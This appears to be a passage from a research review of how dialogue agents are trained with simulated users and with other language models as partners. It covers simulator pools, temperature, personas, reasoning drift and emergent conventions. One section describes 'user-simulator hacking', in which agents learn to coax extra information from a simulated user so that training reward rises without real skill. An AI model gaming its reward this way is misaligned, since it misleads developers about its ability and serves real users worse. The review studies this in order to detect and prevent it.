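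The booking systems had much less freedom. At each turn, a system chose one of six actions, such as asking what kind of restaurant the user wanted, and a template turned the choice into English. Shi and colleagues chose this design because earlier work had found that systems behaved badly when they learned to pick individual words. The templates ruled out language drift, so a system could adapt to its simulator only through its choice of actions. The system earned 1 for completing the task, lost 1 for failing, and lost 0.1 for each additional turn.

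The table shows success rates in per cent. For the last column, 100 online workers tried each system and reported whether it had solved their problem, with a partial solution counting as half.

| Simulator used in training | With that simulator | Average over all six simulators | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda, templates | 97.5 | 82.0 | 81.4 |
| Agenda, retrieved sentences | 90.0 | 93.5 | 90.6 |
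| Agenda, generated sentences | 95.0 | 88.2 | 90.4 |
| Learned, templates | 99.0 | 61.6 | 78.1 |
| Learned, retrieved sentences | 93.5 | 57.3 | 82.3 |
| Learned, generated sentences | 77.0 | 46.1 | 60.7 |

The system with the highest score in training, 99.0%, was one of the worst with people. The average score over all six simulators better predicted how systems would do with people, although it exaggerated the differences between them. Shi and colleagues recommend testing with several simulators when a test with people is too expensive.

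A change in the simulator's wording alone could cause a large drop in success. The system trained with the simulator that used an agenda and templates succeeded 97.5% of the time with that simulator, but only 54.0% of the time with one that followed the same kind of agenda but used retrieved sentences instead of templates. The system's input included a count of the words in the user's last message, so it could have come to rely on the templates' limited vocabulary.

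The learned simulators had a different weakness. They mainly reproduced the most common paths through the human conversations and seldom asked, for example, whether anything else was on offer. The agenda simulators had an explicit rule for making this request, so the systems trained with them had practised answering it before real users made it.

A simulator that sounded more human did not always train a better system. Ten volunteers read conversations between each simulator and a rule-based booking system, then rated the simulator's overall quality. The learned simulator with templates averaged 4.74 and the agenda simulator with retrieved sentences averaged 3.74, but the system trained with the lower-rated simulator solved more problems for people.

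### Drawing the difficult simulator more often

In *One Cannot Stand for Everyone!*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained one booking system with four simulators. Three came from the earlier study (agenda with templates, agenda with retrieved sentences, and learned with templates), and the fourth was a small GPT-2 language model trained on simulated and human conversations. They kept the earlier study's other three simulators for testing.

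Training with the simulators one after another worked badly. After training with the two agenda simulators in turn, the system succeeded 93.0% of the time with the one that retrieved sentences. Its success rate with that simulator fell to 59.5% after training with the learned simulator and to 47.5% after training with the GPT-2 one. The agents of Thomas and colleagues had similarly overwritten their codes when they spent a long time with a new partner.

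Drawing a simulator at random for each conversation avoids this, but it trains the system as much on users it already handles well as on difficult ones. Liu and colleagues therefore adapted a method for the *multi-armed bandit*, the problem of choosing repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts. Their system trained for 100,000 steps of one conversation each. For the first 40,000, all simulators were equally likely. After that, they paused training every 2,000 steps, tested the system in 200 conversations with each simulator, and recalculated the probability of drawing each one.

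Let $\bar{x}_j$ be the latest success rate with simulator *j*, $T_j$ the number of times the program has drawn it, and *t* the number of steps so far. The probability $p_j$ of drawing it next comes from three formulas:

$$\hat{x}_j=\bar{x}_j+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{T_j}},\qquad z_j=\frac{1}{\hat{x}_j-\tau\min_i\bar{x}_i},\qquad p_j=\frac{z_j}{\sum_i z_i}$$

The constant τ, which was 0.75, controls how strongly the rule favours hard simulators. Suppose the success rates are 0.60, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.95, and the square-root term is 0.04 for each simulator. Adding 0.04 to each rate and subtracting 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 gives denominators of 0.19, 0.39, 0.39 and 0.54. The program draws the hardest simulator 43% of the time, the two in the middle 21% each, and the easiest 15%. In the experiment, the agenda simulator with retrieved sentences was the hardest to learn and received 45.1% of the draws.

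In the original bandit method, the square-root term is a bonus that encourages trying neglected options, but in this rule it is in a denominator, so it makes a neglected simulator slightly less likely to be selected. The rule protects against forgetting by keeping some chance of selection for every simulator and increasing a simulator's share if the system gets worse with it.

The next table compares this system with three others. The "merged" simulator was a single GPT-2 model trained on conversations pooled from the agenda simulators and from people.

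| Training | Three held-out simulators | All seven simulators | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single simulator (agenda, retrieved sentences) | 92.3% | 91.7% | 84% |
| One merged simulator | 91.3% | 90.0% | 90% |
| Four simulators, equal odds | 93.4% | 92.4% | 92% |
| Four simulators, adaptive odds | 94.7% | 92.9% | 92% |

The adaptive rule made training faster but hardly changed the final result. The benefit of using four simulators is also uncertain. Five volunteers each held ten conversations with every system, so the success rates of 92% and 84% represent 46 and 42 successes out of 50, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The agent trained with the merged simulator did nearly as well with people as the one trained with the pool, which suggests that one simulator can supply much of the variety of several.

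Almost all the improvement with held-out simulators came from the learned simulator that generated its own sentences. The best single-simulator system succeeded with it 82.0% of the time, and the adaptive system 90.0%. But a system trained only with the GPT-2 simulator reached 92.0%, so the pool may have helped mainly because it included a simulator that behaved like the held-out one. The other two held-out simulators shared their rules or their network with members of the pool, and the adaptive system did no better with them than the best single-simulator system.

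### A pool with the wrong members

Liu and colleagues also trained a system with three of the four simulators, leaving out the agenda simulator that retrieved sentences. When tested with that simulator, the system succeeded about 55% of the time. A system trained only with the agenda simulator that used templates had succeeded 54% of the time, so adding two more simulators barely improved performance with this kind of user.

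Over all seven simulators, the three-simulator system averaged 85.4%, compared with 91.7% for the system trained with the missing simulator alone. Excluding that simulator from both averages leaves the two systems about level, at 90% and 92%. Training with that one simulator therefore worked at least as well as training with three others. The simulator combined sentences that people had typed with rules that made it ask for a wide range of things. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, it used 383 different words, while the template version used 180.

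Near-duplicates add little variety to a pool. Liu and colleagues expanded their pool to eight simulators by adding four more language models, three of which imitated individual agenda simulators. The larger pool still helped the system learn faster, but the adaptive rule lost much of its advantage. They suggest this was because some simulators were so similar that the best odds of choosing each one were close to equal.

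Tang, Kulkarni and Yang (2021) warn in *High-Quality Diversification for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* that errors in the conversations of learned user models can quickly spread into the agent's behaviour. Their method uses a varied set of such models but limits how much the agent interacts with them. The warning applies especially to a rule that assigns more training to simulators with low success rates, because the rate can be low either when a simulator behaves like a demanding customer or when it talks nonsense.

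### One model at two temperatures

A developer can build a user simulator by giving a chat model a goal and telling it to act as the customer. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained customer-service agents with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the simulated user. The agents wrote their own replies and could change a database, for instance to make a booking. A program rewarded them for bringing the database closer to the correct final state.

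This reward is hard to game because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the conversation, but an agent can still exploit the simulated user. It might learn to phrase questions so that the simulator reveals more than a customer would, and so reach the correct state without learning to work it out. Zeng and colleagues call this *user-simulator hacking*. They describe agents that adapt to one model's predictable phrasing and earn ever higher training rewards without getting better at the task in general.

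To study it, they varied the simulator's *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly a language model favours its likeliest next word. With a temperature of 0.1, the agent's training reward rose faster and ended higher than with 1.0. But on τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks with a simulated user, the agent trained at 1.0 maintained its performance. The one trained at 0.1 got worse, so a developer who looked only at the training reward would have picked the wrong agent.

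A short calculation shows what the setting does. If a model gives two words the probabilities $p_a$ and $p_b$ at temperature 1, their ratio at temperature *T* is

$$\left(\frac{p_a}{p_b}\right)^{1/T}$$

Suppose an agent asks a leading question, and at a temperature of 1 the simulated user reveals a useful detail 70% of the time and otherwise withholds it. (These figures are invented, and the example treats the reply as a single choice.) The agent then has some reason to learn what to do without the detail. At a temperature of 0.1, the odds of 7 to 3 become about 4,800 to 1, so the agent can depend on the question.

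But suppose real customers give the detail away only 20% of the time. The agent trained with the simulator at temperature 1 has still practised with a user who does so 70% of the time. Changing the temperature makes the simulator's choices more or less predictable without changing which ones it prefers. A much higher temperature would bring the odds closer to even, but only by making every word more equally likely, and the sentences would soon stop making sense. Raising the temperature therefore varies one partner's wording but leaves its knowledge and eagerness to help the same in every conversation, whereas a second partner would add different preferences.

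The test on τ²-Bench may also have been easy. In the main results, DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user there too, so the agent faced new tasks with a familiar partner. The best agent completed 79.5% of the tasks, compared with 40.7% for the model it started from, but this large improvement doesn't show how the agent would do with a user who talks differently.

### Personas, bigger models and human messages

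A developer can try to vary the simulated users by giving one model different personas or by changing the underlying model. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) compared both methods with a simulator trained on human messages. They changed only the simulator, so every assistant started as the same small 3-billion-parameter model and learned by the same algorithm from the same two language-model judges.

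The main simulators all used one larger model, with 14 billion parameters:

- a plain role-player, which received an instruction to act as a user with a certain aim
- a role-player whose conversations opened with a message that a real user had written
- a role-player with a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user who expects short answers
- a fine-tuned simulator, which had learned to predict what people wrote next in WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and chatbots

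The table's first column of figures gives the share of comparisons each trained assistant won against the starting assistant on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from WildChat users. The other two columns give the judges' average scores, out of 100, for conversations with two of the simulators.

| Simulator used in training | Wins against starting assistant | Score with plain role-player | Score with fine-tuned simulator |
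|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting assistant) | – | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Plain role-player | 55.4% | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Role-player, real first message | 59.9% | 87.6 | 78.2 |
| Role-player with personas | 61.3% | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Fine-tuned on human messages | 68.4% | 88.7 | 82.5 |

The four trained assistants scored almost the same when the plain role-player was the user, but their scores differed by almost ten points with the fine-tuned simulator. Its users withheld information and left things unclear, which the role-players rarely did. With the fine-tuned simulator, the assistant trained with real first messages also fell further behind in later turns, while with a role-player the gap stayed about the same. A test with an easy partner can therefore hide a problem that appears in long conversations.

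Personas helped only a little. In a direct comparison on WildBench, the assistant trained with personas won 51.0% of the time against the one trained with real first messages, which is about even. When Suh and colleagues rebuilt the persona simulator with newer models of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, the resulting assistants beat the starting one 60.0% and 63.3% of the time, not significantly different from the original 61.3%.

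Simulator size did matter when the simulators were fine-tuned on human messages. Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters won 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of the time against the starting assistant. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently but no more like a person, while a larger fine-tuned model captures more of how people write. However, each assistant trained with only one underlying simulator model, so the experiment doesn't show what training with a mixture of models would do.

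WildBench may favour the fine-tuned simulator because both come from WildChat. The researchers also ran a study with 283 people, which avoids this problem. Each person worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement for at least five turns and chose between two assistants' replies at every turn.

| Comparison | Share of choices | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned simulator over starting assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
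| Fine-tuned simulator over plain role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |
| Plain role-player over starting assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |

Training with the plain role-player had raised the assistant's score with that partner by 20 points, but people could not tell the difference. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that an agent can fit a frozen simulator without becoming more useful to anyone else. The study did not include the assistant trained with personas, so it is unclear whether people would have noticed its smaller disadvantage. It also covered only writing tasks and measured only which reply people liked. On WildBench, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage was largest in creative writing and not significant in mathematics and coding, where success depends less on managing the conversation.

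### One simulator tested under nine others

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, went further in building a single faithful simulator. They were partly responding to a result on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. They kept the same agent, based on GPT-5.5, and changed only who played the customer.

| Who played the customer | Tasks the agent completed |
|---|---|
| Real users | 63.6% |
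| Three leading commercial models | 82.4–84.4% |
| Two small general-purpose models | 47.6% and 48.7% |
| Simulators trained for the purpose | Within 10.3 points of real users |

The commercial models made the agent's job much too easy because developers train them to be helpful and explicit, and they behave that way even when playing a customer. The small models made the job too hard, so neither kind gives an agent realistic practice.

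MIMESIS comes in two sizes, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. Phan and colleagues trained it in three stages:

1. The model learned to predict the human side of real conversations with assistants.
2. It learned from a dataset called ThoughtTrace, in which people had reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. The simulator now wrote a private thought before each message.
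3. It practised many simulation tasks by trial and error. One of them taught it 13 patterns of behaviour found in ThoughtTrace, such as judging by criteria it hadn't mentioned, gradually changing what it asked for, and refusing to clarify. The reward covered whether the behaviour came at a suitable moment, seemed natural and fitted the facts of the case. The simulator lost reward if it described the behaviour instead of acting it out.

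On a test that compares simulated conversations with human ones, the larger version scored 94.0, while the best commercial model, Claude Opus 5, scored 80.6. Most of the difference was in how the simulator released information and paced the conversation. The commercial models could already keep to a persona almost perfectly, which may help explain why personas helped so little in Suh and colleagues' work.

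The researchers then froze the 9-billion-parameter version and trained an agent with it in interactive tasks. They used the same algorithm to train another agent with GPT-5.5 as the user. They tested both agents in eight task environments, with nine user models that neither agent had trained with. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher with all nine, with an average of 29.54 compared with 26.10 for the other agent. Its lead ranged from 1.46 points with Claude Opus 5 to 4.55 with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

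This is a counterexample to the idea that an agent needs many partners to cope with strangers. But MIMESIS is one partner with a wide range of behaviour, and the 13 patterns were deliberately included to add variety. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of resembling people from the benefit of being varied or difficult. Retraining the agent with the 13 patterns removed from the simulator would help separate these effects.

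It is also unclear how much the GPT-5.5 agent suffered from fitting its partner's quirks. If it had fitted them, it should have had an advantage with GPT-5.6, which is presumably a close relative of GPT-5.5. But it scored 26.85 with GPT-5.6, only slightly above its average, while the MIMESIS agent scored 31.10. The problem may have been too little practice with awkward customers rather than tricks that work only on GPT-5.5. Comparing the two agents' scores when GPT-5.5 plays the user would make this clearer.

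The nine results all come from the same two agents, so they are not independent confirmations. If one training run happened to go well, that agent would look better with every user. The comparison shows that the agent learned something that works beyond its own simulator, but it doesn't show whether this also works with people, because all nine users were programs.

Phan and colleagues also used the simulator's output to coach the agent. After a conversation, a coaching model reads the simulated user's private thought and next message, then writes a short note on how the agent's reply could have been better. A copy of the agent, given the note, rates each word of the original reply, and training makes the agent more likely to use the words the copy rates higher. This raised the average to 31.09, with gains under all nine users. It also makes the agent more dependent on one partner, since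 the private thoughts come from the simulator and could be wrong about what a person would think.

### What variety and fidelity each catch

We can divide an agent's score with simulator *k* into three parts:

$$R_k=H+B+Q_k$$

*H* is the score the agent would get with people, *B* is an error common to all the simulators, and $Q_k$ is an error peculiar to simulator *k*. The average over *K* simulators is

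$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_k=H+B+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}Q_k$$

If the individual errors are independent and equally large on average, using four simulators instead of one halves the errors' typical effect on the score, and using 100 reduces it to a tenth. The common error *B* stays the same however many simulators are used.

The scores for the three commercial models on τ-bench were within 2 points of one another and about 20 points above the score with real users. A pool of all three would therefore have been about as misleading as any one of them. Similarities between language models could make this common, even when the models come from different companies.

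The same division applies to training, since an agent can increase its reward by raising any of the three parts. A trick that works with only one of four simulators, like a private shorthand, adds little to the average reward, but a trick that works with all four because each is too helpful keeps its full effect on that average.

| Failure | Would several simulators catch it? | Would a more faithful simulator catch it? |
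|---|---|---|
| A certain phrase draws hints from one model only | Probably, if the others ignore the phrase | Only if its training happened to remove the weakness |
| Every model is too cooperative | No | Yes, if it learned from people who were not |
| Simulated users never make a certain request | Only if one of them makes it | Yes, if the request is common enough in the human data |
| The agent's replies become unlike anything in the human data | Perhaps, if the models react differently | Not reliably, because it has no examples to follow |

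Where researchers have measured both kinds of failure with language models, fidelity to human users has mattered more than variety among simulators. The commercial simulators shared an error much larger than the differences between them, and fine-tuning on human messages improved assistants more than adding personas or changing the model did. But Shi and colleagues also trained simulators on human data, and with only 1,310 conversations, these simulators learned to imitate the typical user and missed less common requests. WildChat and ThoughtTrace offer far more data, but a developer with a specialised product may be closer to the position of Shi and colleagues and would do well to add hand-written users for the cases missing from the data.

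The two remedies can be combined. A developer could fine-tune several models on the same human conversations and draw one at random for each task. These models would probably make more varied mistakes about people than one model sampled at a high temperature, though a gap in the data would affect them all. A fair test would train each agent with either one faithful simulator, several faithful simulators or several role-players, keep the number of conversations the same, and then have people use the agents.

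A frozen simulator also becomes outdated as the agent changes. It learned how people respond to older assistants, and training may lead the agent to give replies that no assistant had given before. Suh and colleagues suggest starting short simulated exchanges from the middle of real conversations, or retraining the simulator periodically. Retraining it on new conversations between people and the agent would keep it close to human reactions. Updating it on task reward together with the agent would instead turn it into a learning partner, and Shi and colleagues caution that two agents trained this way may exploit the task.

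## Language models as one another's partners

Training with several partners gives little protection against quirks they all share, as the commercial user simulators illustrated. Suppose each partner responds usefully to a fifth of all odd phrases. If four partners have unrelated quirks, only one odd phrase in 625 works with all of them (0.2⁴). If they share the same quirks, one in five works with all of them, and the agent can use those phrases as freely as with a single partner.

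A developer who builds a pool of partners from language models will probably start with copies of one model, or with several models trained on much of the same text. This shared training gives them all English, which the developer wants, but may also give them the same quirks. Further training can make the copies differ, but it can also move them away from English.

### Separate runs from one model

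The closest measurement of how far copies of a model diverge comes from an experiment without partners. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* describes models that learned to solve maths problems from a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The models write out their reasoning before answering, but the reward does not depend on how the reasoning is worded. For comparison, other copies learned by imitating worked solutions.

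The paper defines drift with the same kind of divergence that measured misreading in the referential game:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,D_{KL}\!\left(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

Here *x* is a problem, $P_{\text{human}}$ gives the probability that a person would write a given solution (both the reasoning and the answer), and π gives the probability that the model would. The researchers prove that imitating a fixed set of solutions puts an upper limit on drift, whereas training on reward does not. They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach.

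That last theorem doesn't show that accuracy requires unreadable wording, because its definition of drift also counts being more accurate than people. Suppose 10% of people's solutions contain mistakes, and a model writes the same solutions in the same words but produces the mistaken ones less often. If one in a thousand of its solutions is mistaken, its drift is 0.37 nats (the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits). At one in a million, the drift is 1.06 nats, and if the model never makes a mistake, the drift is infinite.

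Nobody knows $P_{\text{human}}$, so the experiments measured legibility instead. The researchers trained three small base models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on the same school maths problems, five times each on reward and five times each on worked solutions. They cut off each trained model's reasoning at ten points, from the start to nine tenths of the way through. Other models, which were not shown the problem, then had to predict the answer it went on to give. Some of these readers were chat models from outside the experiment, and others were sister runs, trained from the same base by the same method.

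The last two columns of the table show the difference in area under the legibility curve between reward training and training on worked solutions. A negative number means reward training made the reasoning harder to follow. The area isn't a percentage, so only the sign and relative size of the difference are informative.

| Base model | Accuracy, trained on reward | Accuracy, trained on solutions | Legibility to outside models | Legibility to sister runs |
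|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Llama and Gemma could solve very few problems at the start. Qwen could already solve many but kept writing after giving its answer, and about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. The researchers conclude that drift arises when a task requires new behaviour, and that each run drifts in its own direction. The drift was mild. For example, in one problem, grooming a dog costs $100 before a discount. A reward-trained Llama wrote that the dog itself cost $100, then subtracted the discount and gave the right price for the grooming.

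The claim that the runs drifted in separate directions is plausible, but these numbers don't establish it. The runs had all imitated the same solutions, so they shared a style. Reasoning that is unclear to everyone would also be less legible to sister runs, even if they had all drifted the same way. For both Llama and Gemma, legibility fell less for sister runs than for outside models, even when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy. The sisters may therefore have shared some of the drift, although they also differ from the outside models in how well they read. It would help to know whether each run could follow its own reasoning better than its sisters'.

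None of these models had a partner, so any conclusion about a partner pool is an inference. Models from separate runs would probably add some variety on a task that requires new behaviour, as long as the developer freezes them before they can learn one another's wording. On a task the base model can nearly do already, they might be near-duplicates, as Qwen's runs seem to have been. Either way, the models can differ only where training changed them, so the whole pool would share any quirk of the base model that training did not change.

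### Programs that meet for the first time

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested language models with partners, giving them no chance to agree on conventions beforehand. The researchers prompted the models without training them further, so any conventions came from what the models had already learned.

In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob is behind a wall. Alice can turn on a light that Bob sees, leave it off, lose 5 points to remove the wall, or end the game for 1 point. Bob can then name the animal, which earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or stop and take half a point. The light can mean "cat" or "dog", and either code earns the full 10 points if both players use it. Removing the wall nets 5 points with any sensible partner.

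If Bob always guesses, and reads the light as Alice intends with probability *q*, signalling earns 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) on average, which exceeds 5 only when *q* is above 75%. With a stranger who is equally likely to use either code, *q* is 50% and signalling earns nothing on average.

In one version of the test, each model wrote a program that could play both roles. The researchers could then pair a program with itself, with another program by the same model, or with a program by a different model. The prompt asked for programs that would do well with unfamiliar partners.

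| Model | With itself | With another program by the same model | With other models' programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| Average | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

Almost all the programs did very well in self-play, but their average score with other models' programs was lower than what Alice could have earned by ending the game at once. Models seem to differ greatly in how much variety their copies would bring to a pool of partners, though the figures for same-model pairs are rough because each comes from only three pairings. Several programs by Gemini 3 Pro would have amounted to the same partner repeated, whereas those by Claude Opus 4.5 often used opposite codes.

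Models from different companies also clashed often in this game, which makes them look like promising partners for a pool, but in another game they agreed almost perfectly without any contact. The first player held card 1 or 2 and chose A, B or C, and the second player saw the choice. B always earned 8 points. Players could earn 10 with either of two opposite codes, A for card 1 and C for card 2 or the reverse, if both players used the same one. The models' programs averaged 9.87 with themselves and 9.53 with other models' programs, because they independently matched A with 1 and C with 2.

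An agent trained with all five models could therefore use this code with every partner from the start, and switching partners would not discourage it. Whether that matters depends on whether people would use the same code. Many would probably also match A with 1, but the researchers did not test this game with people.

A habit that all the models have learned can also compete with a better plan. In the original version of the card game, the only code that always scores 10 points uses A for card 2 and C for card 1. Some programs used it and others kept to alphabetical order, so programs averaged only 6.48 points when paired with those written by other models.

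### Conventions that seem natural to one side

When the models chose their moves one at a time instead of writing programs, their written reasoning showed how their codes could clash. Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that neither code was inherently better, then chose "light on" for the cat, reasoning that an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called the opposite reading "the natural convention" and guessed a dog. Neither model gave enough weight to the possibility that its partner might default to a different code.

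Hayler and colleagues then told each model that its partner was an identical copy. This should have helped a model with a stable idea of what is natural, since its copy would have the same idea. Instead, GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so the light carried no information. Being told that its partner was a copy made the model more willing to rely on a shared convention but did not give it one.

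Small changes in wording also affected the models' choices, even though the rewards stayed the same. Replacing "light on" and "light off" with a red and a blue light made the GPT models remove the wall more often, but made two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, remove it less often. Translating the game into German changed the choices too. Translation can reverse a code based on alphabetical order, because "cat" comes before "dog" but "Hund" comes before "Katze".

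Developers might use this sensitivity in training by describing the same task to each partner in different words or in a different language, so that a code tied to the labels in one description would fail with partners given another. Unlike *Other-Play*, this would not change the words in the agents' messages. The experimenters did not train any agents this way, and the method would do little to prevent habits that persist when the description changes.

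Newer models did not consistently do better. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 5 went from never removing the wall to removing it 74% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it at most 11% of the time, far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

The researchers got better results by telling all the agents to avoid any move that depended on an arbitrary convention, such as a signal that could just as well have meant the opposite. Every pairing of four models then scored exactly 5, because both players chose the safe option. But the instruction lowered scores in a ten-round version of a similar game, where players could settle on a code as they went along. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points without the instruction and scored 50 with it, because they gave up points to reveal the answer in every round.

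A dialogue agent could not follow such an instruction literally because nearly every word is an arbitrary convention, which is also why *Other-Play* can't teach English.

### A population that agrees on a letter

The models in those experiments had not interacted before. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) instead had models play repeatedly with changing partners, as in the standard method of partner switching. Each population consisted of copies of a single model, either one of three Llama models or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now several generations old.

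A typical population had 24 agents. In each round, the program drew two at random, and each picked one of ten letters. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. The prompt listed the agent's last five games, including both players' choices and the score, but did not mention a population. The agents' parameters never changed, so an agent could adapt only through this short memory. The letters appeared in a random order each time so that agents couldn't match by always picking the first in the list.

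At first, several letters were about equally common. One then spread quickly until every agent chose it every time. This took about 15 rounds per agent for three of the models and longer for the oldest Llama. Populations of 200 reached a consensus at a similar speed. Neither random pairing nor adding partners therefore prevented a shared dialect. This fits the earlier results with agents that both speak and listen, although those agents learned by changing their parameters.

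When the list contained the whole alphabet, populations always settled on A as their convention, because individual agents strongly preferred it from the start. With A removed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents showed no significant preference among ten letters in their first choices, yet some letters became the group's convention more often than others.

Ashery and colleagues traced this bias in games with only two letters. When the letters were M and Q, for example, agents at first chose both about equally often. After a success they kept their letter 99.4% of the time, and after a failure they switched 97.3% of the time. The bias appeared in the third game, where agents chose M 84.8% of the time after one pattern of two failures, but chose Q only 45.1% of the time after the same pattern with M and Q swapped. Small differences like this made M more common in successful games, and success then reinforced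 it. Testing each agent once, before it had any history, would have missed the bias.

A bias like this can make a private convention look less private than it is. If $p_i$ is the probability that a population settles on letter *i*, two separate populations settle on the same letter with probability

$$\sum_i p_i^2$$

If ten letters are equally likely to win, two populations that settle on a letter independently will choose the same one 10% of the time. The chance rises to about 28% if one letter wins half the time and the others share the rest equally, and to about 81% if one letter wins 90% of the time. Two populations of the same model could therefore have a high cross-play score because they share a bias, even though their convention means nothing to anyone else. Populations built from different models would be a stricter test, since the preferred letters varied between models. Hayler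 and colleagues' card game shows that even this test can miss a habit that all the models share.

Ashery and colleagues also tested whether a minority could change a convention. They waited until a population agreed on one letter, then added agents that always chose the other. With enough of these agents, the whole population switched. The number needed depended on the model and the letter, and it took more agents to displace a letter the population was biased towards. The researchers cite an experiment in which the threshold for groups of people was about 25%.

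For dialogue agents, frozen speakers of English could serve as the committed minority. In the made-up example, using the shorthand scored higher than using English only if more than seven eighths of the partners knew it. Frozen partners never learn it, so if more than one partner in eight were a frozen English speaker, English would be the better choice even after every other partner had learned the shorthand. This assumes that the learning partners still understand English and that the agent can't tell who is frozen. If the learning partners have forgotten English, the agent would lose reward by speaking it to them, and the frozen share would have to be much larger. Ashery and colleagues' agents were closer to this second case, since they lost points whenever their letters didn't match.

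### A model that trained with itself and improved with people

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) found a case where training a model with itself made it much better with people. This is a useful counterexample to the expectation that such training should make a model worse with people if its copies readily form conventions, although the model they used, GPT-3.5, is now long out of date.

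Two players had to divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each had a private list of what the items were worth to them. They exchanged messages and then each submitted a private proposal for the items they would take. If the two proposals didn't add up to the whole collection, neither player scored. If *X* is the value of a player's own items and *Y* the value of the partner's, the player's reward was

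$$R=X+\lambda Y$$

With λ = 1, the game was fully cooperative. With λ = 0, which Liao and colleagues call semi-competitive, each player was rewarded only for its own items. With λ = −1, one player's gain was the other's loss.

In each round of training, two copies of the model played 500 games. The researchers kept the dialogues with above-average rewards and trained the model to imitate them, then repeated the process up to ten times. They used no human dialogues in the main experiments. Sixty online workers played a total of 1,175 games with versions of the model from different stages of training.

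The table shows results before training and, after the arrow, the results Liao and colleagues report for the trained model. The agreement rates are from the end of ten rounds, but the cooperative score with people peaked earlier, at 11.6, and then declined.

| Measure | With a copy | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative score (maximum 19) | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Semi-competitive score (maximum 10) | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |
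| Cooperative games ending in agreement | 6.8% → 91.0% | 32.7% → 64.0% |
| Semi-competitive games ending in agreement | 6.8% → 96.4% | 13.3% → 76.5% |

Most of the improvement came from more games ending in agreement. The original model often invented items, contradicted itself or submitted invalid proposals. The share of inconsistent messages, measured by an automated check, fell from 24% to 4% in the cooperative game and from 27% to 6% in the semi-competitive one. A partner that follows the rules and keeps track of the items is easier for anyone to deal with, so in this respect the model could improve with both its copy and people. Further training did not raise scores in semi-competitive games where the model and a person reached agreement.

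The game therefore wasn't a demanding test for private conventions. The model started out so badly that it could gain plenty of reward from basic competence, so training may have done little yet to favor a shorthand. In the strictly competitive version, where agreement was worth less, the model improved against its own copies but not against GPT-4. Early tests suggested that it often failed to reach agreement with people.

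The model also showed signs of becoming better suited to its copy than to people. An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if neither player's score can rise without lowering the other's. In the cooperative game, the trained model reached such an outcome in 89.6% of its games with a copy and 38.0% of its games with people. Among games that ended in agreement, the rates were about 98% and 59%. The cooperative dialogues had become much longer, and Liao and colleagues noticed that people sometimes didn't read the long messages in full. A copy can process long messages without difficulty, so nothing in training discouraged them. People also made mistakes, which explains part of the gap.

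Another experiment began with a more competent model. Liao and colleagues first trained GPT-3.5 on semi-competitive dialogues generated by GPT-4, then continued with self-play.

| Stage | Score with a copy | Score with people |
|---|---|---|
| After training on GPT-4's dialogues | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| One round of self-play | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| Two rounds | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Three rounds | 5.6 | 3.6 |

In the third round, the model's score with a copy of itself barely changed, while its score with people fell by more than a third. This would be expected if the model had started to adapt to itself. But this was only one training run, and the drop was much smaller when the model had started from human dialogues (5.7 to 5.5). Random variation between games could account for some of the drop.

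### What the model brought from pretraining

Liao and colleagues note that small networks trained by self-play on the same game had drifted from human language, even when they started from human dialogues. They offer three possible reasons why GPT-3.5 did better. Ten rounds may have been too few for it to overfit to its copy. Better language models may be less prone to harm from self-play. And a pretrained model may act somewhat like a population, because it learned from text by many people and can imitate different kinds of speaker.

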